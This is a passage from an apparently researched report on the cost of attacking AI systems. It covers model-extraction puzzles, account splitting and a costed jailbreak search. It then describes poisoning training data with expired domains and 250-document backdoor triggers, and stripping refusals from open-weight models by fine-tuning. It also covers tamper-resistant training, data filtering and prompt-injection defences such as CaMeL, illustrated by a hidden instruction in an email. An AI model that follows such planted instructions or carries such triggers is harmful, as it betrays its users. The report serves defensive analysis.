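| Attacker with photographs from another collection | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Attacker with artificial pictures | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Attacker with photographs of the same kind | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

The puzzles made the attacker with the wrong photographs wait about 174 times as long, while the ordinary user waited only 23 percent longer. But they hardly slowed the most successful attacker, because this attacker had photographs like those in the training data and so sent queries that looked the same as an ordinary user's. This attacker also learned more from each answer by using a training method that learns from unlabelled pictures as well. The defence therefore works best against people who lack suitable data, and such data may be easy to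 collect for common subjects.

Honest users with unusual data could be mistaken for thieves. In the tests, ordinary users were assumed to send pictures similar to the training data. A hospital that used the service on scans from a new type of machine might get high scores and have to solve the puzzles.

The burden in money is also much smaller than one might expect from a 174-fold increase. If an hour on one processor costs 5 cents, the extra 24 hours cost about $1.20 and the 34 days cost about $41. An attacker in a hurry can rent more processors. To deter attackers with large budgets, the provider would need much harder puzzles, which would make the delay for ordinary users matter more.

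Extra accounts also weaken the defence, because the difficulty of the puzzles depends on each account's total. Suppose the puzzle time doubles for every 100 points that total is above normal. An account 1,000 points above normal faces puzzles 1,024 times as long as the basic one. If the attacker spreads the same queries over ten accounts, each is only 100 points above normal and its puzzles are twice as long as the basic one. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty from each query's own score instead, so that splitting the queries would save the attacker no time, but they left testing this to future work.

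### Cheap attacks that are easy to notice

A low fee doesn't necessarily make an attack practical. In 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search beat a leading classifier for about 330 dollars, but the search had taken months to develop and used about 660,000 queries on accounts exempt from bans.

Few people could send 660,000 suspicious queries unnoticed, even though almost anyone could afford the 330-dollar fee. Suppose the filters flag half of the queries and the provider closes an account after 50 flags. The attacker would then need 6,600 accounts, which at 5 dollars each would cost 33,000 dollars, 100 times the query fee. Each new account also gives the provider another chance to trace the attacker through a payment or an internet address, which raises the chance of getting caught, q in the profit formula.

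This protection depends on whether the provider can connect the accounts. If an attacker spread the same search over 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic counted in the distillation campaigns, each account would make fewer than 28 queries, so none would reach 50 flags. Buying the accounts would cost $120,000, but renting them from a reseller for a few days might cost far less.

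## Resisting changes to the model: poisoned data and fine-tuning

Poisoning and fine-tuning attacks change the model's parameters, while attacks that only send queries do not. A poisoner plants material in the training data before the developer trains the model, and each planted sample takes resources. An attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model after its release, which takes training steps, data and skill. Neither attack requires querying the developer's service, so account bans, rate limits and fees do not stop either one.

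### Buying a place in the training data

Most research on poisoning assumed the attacker could get samples into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how much that would cost.

Many large image collections are too big to distribute, or raise copyright problems, so their maintainers publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each image. Anyone training on the collection downloads the images from the original sites, sometimes years later. By then some of the sites' domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy one and put different images at the old addresses. The attacker can't change the captions, so they look for addresses whose captions already suit the attack.

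In 2023, an attacker could have bought expired domains for less than 60 dollars a year and controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 of the about 408 million captioned images it lists. Older collections are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, but COYO-700M was exposed on the day it came out, when expired domains worth less than 1,000 dollars hosted 0.1 percent of its images.

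To see whether so few images could do harm, the team replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. They replaced only images at web addresses that an attacker could have bought for 1,000 dollars in total. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60 percent of the time. In a second test, it labeled a harmless picture unsafe for work more than 90 percent of the time.

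Carlini and colleagues also bought a few expired domains for each collection and logged the requests without serving any pictures. They counted over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the collections for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way and found none.

Wikipedia is open to a similar attack because many developers train on periodic copies of it. Editors usually remove vandalism, but an edit made just before a copy is taken stays in that copy permanently. From past edits, and without making any of their own, the team estimated that an attacker could have put malicious edits into 6.5 percent of English articles and between 0.95 and 25.3 percent of articles in other languages. They expect that editing limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

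### A fixed number of documents

The cost of a poisoning attack depends on the price of each sample and the number of samples the attack needs. Researchers used to express that number as a share of the training data. For example, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who controlled 0.1 percent of it. If an attack needs a fixed share, large models are safer, because developers train them on more data and the attacker has to plant more samples.

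In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the share of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

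The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the 250 can be compared with the number an attacker would need to poison a fixed 0.1 percent of the training data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents that were enough | Their share of the tokens |
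|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 250 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 250 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 250 | 0.00016% |

Suppose that planting a document costs 1 dollar. If the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, the cost would rise from 7,100 dollars for the smallest model to 154,800 dollars for the largest, whereas a fixed count of 250 documents costs 250 dollars at every model size. A bigger training set also draws on more websites, which gives the attacker more places to plant those documents.

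The team found the same pattern with other triggers, including one that made a model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so an attacker might plant samples by getting hired as one, though Souly and colleagues point out that nobody has closely studied how practical that would be.

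The figure of 250 is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, and it applies to a simple attack of limited value. A competitor might pay to make a model babble, but the team did not test anything as complicated as a trigger that makes an assistant send passwords to a thief. They also did not test whether a trigger planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The German trigger slowly lost its effect when they continued training on clean text. The largest commercial models also train on trillions of tokens, far beyond the range of the experiment. Still, a developer can no longer assume that a large amount of clean data will cancel the effect of poisoned data.

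### Making poison harder to plant

A maintainer can protect a dataset from attackers who buy expired domains by publishing a hash of each picture along with its address. The downloading program then discards any picture whose hash no longer matches, even if only one pixel has changed. Buying the domain later no longer works, so an attacker would have to plant the picture before the maintainer collected it, without knowing which pages the maintainer would choose.

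Six of the collections that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted such hashes after the team warned their maintainers, but three collections published after the warning had none. Checking images against hashes also discards usable data. One collection from 2018 had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Website owners had resized or re-encoded many of the non-matching images for innocent reasons. A looser hash that ignores small changes would keep these images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to match it.

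For Wikipedia, the simplest remedy is for its operators to hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. An attacker would then have to keep a malicious edit in place for a day instead of a few minutes. From past editing records, the team estimates that this would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 percent. An attacker could still choose articles that few people read, or make changes that look correct to a human editor.

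A general crawl of the web has no trusted original to check it against and no editors to correct it. A developer can restrict the crawl to trusted sources, but then has to decide which sources to trust and loses the text from the rest. The developer can also accept a picture and caption only if they appear together on many unrelated sites, so that an attacker has to control many sites to plant one sample.

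A developer can prove how many samples an attack needs, which none of these measures does, by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part, and having the models vote. The vote limits what one planted sample can do, whereas the puzzle scheme used a similar vote to measure how much each answer revealed. A hash of each sample's own content assigns it to a single part, so the sample can influence only one model and cannot move other samples into different parts.

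Suppose that 100 models vote on a photograph of a road sign, and 70 say "stop" while 30 say "speed limit". In the worst case, one planted sample completely corrupts the model trained on its part and turns a vote for "stop" into a vote for "speed limit". After 19 planted samples the vote could be 51 to 49, and "stop" still wins. With 20 it could be a tie. In general, an attacker needs at least

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

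planted samples to change the answer. Like the radius in randomised smoothing, this is a true lower bound, but it counts samples and not dollars. At the 0.15 cents per image in the LAION example, 20 images would cost 3 cents, although nobody sells a fraction of a domain.

The defender also gives up accuracy for the certificate, because each model learns from only a hundredth of the data. The method looks unworkable for large language models. To withstand 250 planted documents, the winning answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, so the developer must train at least 501 models. If the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment were divided among them, each would get about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model in the experiment.

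A defender who cannot keep poisoned data out of the training set can still search for it, test the trained model for triggers, and train the model further on clean text before anyone uses it.

### Why refusals come off an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model gets no such second chance against fine-tuning, because the attacker starts work after the release.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that publishing the parameters also rules out most other defences, because users run the model on their own machines. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank one. Users could remove it by deleting a few lines of code, and one posted instructions, saying it took five seconds. The only defences left are those the developer has trained into the parameters, which in most models are refusals.

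Removing a language model's refusals takes very little effort. The model learns what it knows from hundreds of billions of tokens or more, and the developer adds refusals near the end with far less training. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. The abilities stay intact, so a little more training can expose them again.

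*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten specially written examples undid its safety training for less than 20 cents in fees. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and the same attack worked on the open-weight Llama 2. The paper argues from this that restricting open-weight models misses the real weakness, which is present in any model that outsiders can fine-tune. The technique does apply to both kinds of model, but the vendor of a closed model can still refuse a fine-tuning job, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date.

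Removing the refusals counts toward F, the one-time cost in the profit formula. Afterwards the attacker pays only to run the model, and nearly every request succeeds. If one attacker publishes the altered copy, F for everyone else is just the time it takes to download it.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set an ambitious goal for defences of this kind. A released model should be so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch. They call the method task blocking, and they define the attacker's savings in two ways. The first concerns data:

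savings in data = best score from the released model − best score from a blank model

Both scores measure performance on the harmful task after the attacker has fine-tuned each model on the same number of examples and kept the best result of many tries. A blank model is one with random parameters. In a hypothetical case where 100 examples bring an ordinary released model to 80 percent and a blank one to 60 percent, starting from the released model gives the attacker a 20-point advantage. If the released model also reaches only 60 percent, the attacker gains no advantage from it. The second definition holds the score fixed and measures how much computation the attacker saves by starting from the released model. This matters when the attacker has plenty of data, because even a blank model may then eventually learn the task.

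Their training method simulates the attack:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the harmful task for up to 16 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the copy does the harmful task after each step.
3. Adjust the original model so that a copy fine-tuned in this way would do worse.
4. At the same time, train the original on a useful task so that it does not forget everything.
5. Repeat, 50,000 times in the experiment.

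Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to identify each person's profession but resist being fine-tuned to identify their gender, and they replaced the pronouns in the biographies with "they". The simulated attacker tried 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings, with up to 1,000 steps each. At every amount of data tested, the blocked model identified gender about as well as a blank model did, and it could still identify professions. An older method, which removes information about the harmful task without simulating any fine-tuning, gave no protection.

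The team tested only the savings in data and left savings in computation for later work. Their method needs examples of each harmful task, so it cannot block a use that nobody has thought of. Even perfect task blocking would offer limited protection, because the attacker can still build another model or download an unprotected one of similar ability.

### Tamper-resistant training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to a full-sized language model, Llama 3 8B. Their method, TAR, looks for parameters θ that minimise

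λ₁ E[ L₁(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ L₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned it for 64 steps, and E is the average over many such attacks. L₁ is low if the model still lacks the dangerous knowledge after the attack, and L₂ is low if the model before the attack is still good at everything else. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses. This resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers, except that the attacker alters the model's parameters instead of the input image.

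The choice of L₁ was crucial. The team got the best results by training the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible words, which held the simulated attacker back through all 64 steps. When they used the more obvious objective, making the attacker's training go as badly as possible, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered.

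They then tested the model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The scores below are for multiple-choice questions on weapons-related subjects, where guessing would score 25 percent. LLMU is the earlier method that did best after the attacks.

| Subject | No defence | LLMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge lost with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
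| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

The attackers recovered most of the knowledge that LLMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had suppressed. TAR Lowers the model's general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points, which is a lot for a company whose model competes with others. It was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 percent of the time with TAR and 72.5 percent without it.

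The figures after attacks are averages, but a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was weaker against some settings, including a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it changes only a small number of parameters. They thought training against these settings would fix these weaknesses.

Qi and colleagues (2024) later examined how durable such safeguards are. O'Brien and colleagues cite their work and a second study as finding that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple variations of fine-tuning still defeat TAR and a similar defence called SEAM. It also reports tests of attacks that involve no training, which the designers of these defences had not considered.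 TAR with an added layer of protection resisted both kinds of attack better than the other safeguards in the comparison.

Methods that try to erase knowledge from a finished model have done no better. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these "unlearning" methods tend to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Researchers have undone leading ones by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the erased subject, so an attacker would not need to collect dangerous material.

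### Leaving the knowledge out

If fine-tuning only uncovers what a model already knows, the developer can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons.

A quick search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words and cleared the others, more than 90 percent of the total, without further checks. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. Another used a small classifier to re-examine the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training, and the models trained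 on filtered data did as well as the one trained on unfiltered data on subjects other than biology.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, which developers apply after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit Breakers, the defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles had no effect on the filtered models, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

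The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly 100 dollars if each rents for 3 dollars an hour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even if a model resists thousands of steps, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more for very little money. The number of steps is therefore useful for comparing defences but is a poor measure of what an attack costs.

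Data may be a bigger obstacle. The attack used a ready-made set of 24,453 documents, and researchers had spent over $200,000 building that set and its accompanying test questions. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars, plus help from experts, to collect good material. Dangerous documents could be harder to find than the fairly harmless ones in the test. This is a guess, though, because nobody has measured how data quality affects the attack. Collecting the data is also a one-time cost, and a group that had paid it could share the documents or the retrained model.

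Filtering comes closest to the goal that Henderson and colleagues set, because the attacker has to teach the model one narrow subject almost from scratch. But the attacker can get around it without any training by putting the missing information into the prompt. Filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but none of the defences withstood the passage combined with fine-tuning. How much this matters depends on the attacker, since someone who can already find the right passage may not need the model.

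Filtering seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that only a few documents contain the precise facts a model needs to explain a laboratory procedure, whereas it can learn rudeness from text almost anywhere. They also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often improved the models' scores on the dangerous subject.

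These results come from small models without chat training, tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. To give a finished model the same protection, a developer would have to retrain it from the start. Filtering would also remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and unlike a classifier in front of a closed model, it cannot make an exception for them.

### Once the parameters are public

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that large developers have begun to use such techniques in their open-weight releases, and gives the example of gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in 2025. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes and reported that even these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. This result is more useful to a developer than a count of steps because it shows how much a determined attacker could get out of the model.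 But it depends on how hard OpenAI tried, and the same report describes reliable testing of safeguards as still difficult. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported such a test.

Developers have to test an open-weight model before release because they cannot correct the copies people have downloaded. When someone finds a jailbreak for a closed model, the company can retrain a filter that evening, and the attacker's work may be lost. When someone finds a way to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, the developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, and copies of the old one remain on thousands of computers. Likewise, a company that discovers a planted trigger in its closed model can take the model offline, but an open-weight model with the same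 trigger stays in use wherever people have not heard about the problem or do not bother to replace the model.

Removing an open-weight model's safeguards will probably get easier after release, because anyone can find a better method or share a retrained copy, and the developer can no longer make removal harder. A developer deciding whether to publish a model should therefore ask what someone could do with it once every safeguard is gone.

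## Reducing what a successful attack is worth

A defender can also reduce what an attacker gains from a successful attack, G in the profit formula, while leaving the attack possible. Suppose an email assistant can read its user's messages and files and send mail. The user asks it to summarise the unread messages and send the summary to a colleague, Ana. One of the messages is from a stranger and contains hidden instructions to find the user's contracts and forward them to an outside address. If the assistant follows those instructions, the stranger gets the contracts.

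Training the model to ignore such text does not stop a persistent attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a programming assistant. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. Newer models may do better, but a stranger can send a hundred emails for almost nothing.

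### Taking permissions away

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an assistant have at most two of three abilities in any one session: reading untrustworthy material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the assistant's actions, or the developer should provide another reliable check. The table applies the rule to the email assistant.

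| Permission removed | What the stranger can still gain |
|---|---|
| None | The contracts, and mail sent in the user's name |
| Reading mail from unknown senders | Little, unless the stranger takes over a trusted sender's account |
| Reading private mail and files | Spam or phishing messages sent by the assistant |
| Sending mail to anyone outside a trusted list | A false summary, or a misleading message to a colleague |
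| Sending mail without the user's approval | Whatever the user approves by mistake |

Every restriction makes the assistant less useful. If it cannot open mail from unknown senders, it will miss a new customer's first enquiry, and without access to private mail it can do very little of an email assistant's job.

A list of trusted recipients protects the contracts but doesn't prevent other attacks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails the user's coworker and asks them to approve a risky action or ignore a security alert. The coworker has good reason to trust the message because it comes from the user's account. Hidden text could also make the assistant delete an urgent message.

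Asking the user to approve each email prevents many of these attacks, but a draft can carry stolen information in characters that the screen does not show. A draft is also much harder to check when the user is listening to it on a phone.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, estimated how much harm remains as permissions tighten. They built 13 tasks with 12 tools and rated the severity of each action, from 3 for writing a file to 10 for sending out confidential data. In the simulation below, the attacker fully controls the model and tries every attack in the team's collection.

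| Protection outside the model | Attack success rate | Average harm, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.00 |
| Only tools on an approved list | 92% | 7.08 |
| Strict checks on recipients, file names and other details | 62% | 2.92 |
| Only the actions the task needs, and no confidential data sent out | 23% | 0.69 |
| The same, plus human approval of risky actions | 9% | 0.26 |
| Human approval alone | 100% | 10.00 |

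Limiting the assistant to the actions its task needs cuts the attack success rate by a factor of about 4 and the average harm by a factor of about 14. The success rate therefore understates the benefit of this defence. The attacks that still succeed average 3 points of harm each, because they can only put false information in a permitted report or a bad link in a permitted email. The harm score is also flawed, because it rates every false report at 3 points. A false bank account number in an invoice could cost a company far more than that score suggests.

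Human approval alone is not enough because the attacker can keep asking. If a reviewer misses 10 percent of bad requests, an attacker has a 93 percent chance of getting at least one through in 25 requests, but a 27 percent chance in three. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore suggest that the system automatically refuse further requests after a fixed number in one task. In their simulation, even a reviewer who never tired let a severe action through 92.6 percent of the time without this limit or any other protection.

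The team assumed how reviewers behave rather than observing them, but it tested the task-specific limits with two small open-weight models. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64 and 84 percent of episodes, and the limits let through only 1.3 and 7.7 percent. However, these attacks were fixed in advance.

### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

An assistant can keep all three abilities in Meta's rule if the developer separates the part that reads from the part that acts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to do this. In all six, text from an untrusted source must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The table shows how four of them would apply to the user's request for a summary.

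| Design | How it works | What hidden text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from preset actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the assistant cannot write a summary |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it opens the messages | Change the summary that Ana receives |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each message and may return only a limited answer, such as "urgent" or "not urgent" | Get its own message the wrong label |
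| Dual model | One model uses the tools but never sees the messages, and another reads them but has no tools | Change the summary that Ana receives |

A fifth design deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply. This guards against malicious prompts from users, so it does little to protect the email assistant. In the sixth, the model writes a short program to carry out the request.

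CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses this last design and adds rules about where data may go. It would handle the request as follows:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program that fetches the unread messages, has them summarised and sends the summary to Ana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. For the summary it calls a second model that has no tools.
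3. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it.
4. Before the interpreter sends the summary, it compares these labels with rules that the developer wrote in advance. If Ana may not read one of the messages, it blocks the email.

The stranger's hidden text cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received that text. But suppose the user asks the assistant to reply to the stranger with whatever information the message requests. The program would then search the user's files and send a reply, and the hidden text could still steer the search towards the contracts. CaMeL's labels would block that reply because the stranger is not among the people who may read the contracts.

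Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the simulated tasks in AgentDojo, while an undefended assistant completed 84 percent. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The user therefore loses about one in twelve of the tasks that the undefended assistant could do and pays nearly three times as much for the rest.

Writing the rules also takes work. *AutoDojo* (2026), a tool for testing defences against prompt injection, leaves CaMeL out of one set of tests because CaMeL would have needed extensive rules for each group of tasks.

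CaMeL can also leak information indirectly, as its designers showed. In a hypothetical case, a program sends someone a receipt only if a private file mentions a merger. The receipt contains nothing from the file, but anyone who gets it learns that the file mentions a merger.

### What survived in the 2026 tests

A plan made in advance works badly when the next step depends on what the assistant finds. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are of this kind. They wrote 60 new tasks in which the assistant has to adapt its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. They combined these with attacks to make 560 test cases. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

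| Defence | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

Spotlighting only marks untrusted text, and it left most attacks working. DRIFT starts with a plan but can approve some departures from it. Progent uses a language model to write and update permissions for each task, and ordinary software then checks every action against them. With the larger number of tools in these tests, Progent often blocked tools the assistant needed.

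CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so its attack success rate of zero means little. But Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need replanning, and they told the assistants not to ask the user for confirmation. CaMeL would probably complete more tasks on ordinary email than these results suggest, though fewer than the 77 percent it completed on AgentDojo. The attack success rates are likely to be too low, because the team used one well-known attack wording throughout.

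A small test by Narisetty and colleagues is more encouraging. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack written to get around Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. The team tried only one such attack, on one small model, and left stronger automated attacks for later work.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL that can be added to an existing assistant without rebuilding it. This version checks the assistant's commands against rules drawn only from the user's request, and it produced no clear drop in successful attacks. The result suggests that a partial copy of CaMeL may give little protection, but it does not apply to the full system.

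*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The model writes a plan with alternative branches for what might appear there. This allows another attack, which the paper calls branch steering. An attacker who can't add a step to the plan can still use a fake button to push the assistant onto a harmful branch that the plan already contains.

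COBRA, the defence in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), checks the requests that the assistant sends to websites and other tools, but it cannot judge the meaning of free text or detect when a valid request has a harmful effect. A false summary sent to Ana would therefore get through, as it does with most of the other designs.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may give worse answers than usual, as the tests of Anthropic's filters showed. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Judging whether a model's bomb instructions are good takes an expert, so they used school mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions, which have known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse these subjects, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded the mathematics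 problems to involve bombs, drugs and similar subjects, so that the model's own safety training would make it refuse.

They defined the tax as

(normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

and counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. A model that normally gets 90 percent of questions right and gets 45 percent right after a jailbreak has a tax of 50 percent.

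Jailbreaks varied widely in how much they reduced a model's accuracy. The worst, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92 percent. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing had almost no effect on accuracy, and neither did filling the prompt with many examples of a model complying. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99 percent of the time but reduced accuracy by up to 26 percent. There was no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy, so an attacker can choose one that usually works and leaves accuracy mostly intact.

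Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost no less accuracy when jailbroken than smaller ones, but newer models seem to lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the five, lost 7.7 percent when it could reason at length.

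The difference between the two studies may come from the attacks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks put the request in some kind of code, and a more capable model is better at decoding it. The strongest attack in the newer study, the Boundary Point Jailbreaking search described earlier, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 percent.

Longer jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more, and performance may also fall more on tasks with many steps. In a preliminary test on one such task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 percent. Small losses at each step can add up to a drop of about that size. If a jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each step right by 7.7 percent, the chance of completing six steps in a row falls by about 38 percent.

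All the authors work at Anthropic, and they tested only the company's own models, on harmless questions. They nevertheless advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. This advice seems right, because the tax varies by jailbreak, and the most capable models, which could do the most harm, lose the least performance.

### Vetted access

A vendor can also keep a model's most dangerous capabilities out of the public version and offer them only to people it has checked, so that someone who steals an ordinary account doesn't get them. In September 2026, OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

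Removing functions from a model's public version reduces an attacker's gain more if the vendor releases a separate model that never had those abilities, because a jailbreak then has nothing to recover. If the public model can still write an exploit but refuses to, a jailbreak may recover the ability. Astra's public version has this weakness because it relies on refusals and filters.

Honest users have to apply, prove who they are and use the public version while they wait. A bank's security team can get through this process more easily than a student or a volunteer who maintains free software, although the volunteer's program may run on millions of computers. A vendor that screens applicants more strictly will admit fewer attackers, but it will also turn away more people who would have used the tool to fix flaws.

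The approved accounts also become valuable to thieves. Suppose that getting past the public safeguards costs 50,000 dollars, while tricking an approved user out of a password costs 2,000. The attacker will go after the password, and better filters will make little difference. The risk grows with the number of accounts. If each has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one is 18 percent with 20 accounts and over 99 percent with 500. Attackers may also apply for approval under false names, much as fraudsters exploited Anthropic's programmes for students and security researchers.

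A vendor can make stolen accounts less useful by limiting what each account may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use AI assistants, warns that a valid credential may let someone into a system without establishing which actions they are authorised to take. The same is true of a vetted account. For example, a vendor could let a security firm use its account only from the firm's own computers and only against systems whose owners have agreed to a test. The firm would then have to register each new client before starting work, but a thief with the password could not use the account against a target of their choosing.

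## Why attack costs fall over time and how defenders restore them

Attacking a vendor's new model may cost 2,000 dollars at first and almost nothing for most attackers a month later, even though the model has not changed. Most of the 2,000 dollars is F, the one-time cost of finding a method, which only the first attacker has to pay. Later attackers can copy the method, and better software makes the next method cheaper to find. Vendors can restore the cost by changing their safeguards often enough that attackers have to keep paying to find new methods.

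### Copying and transfer

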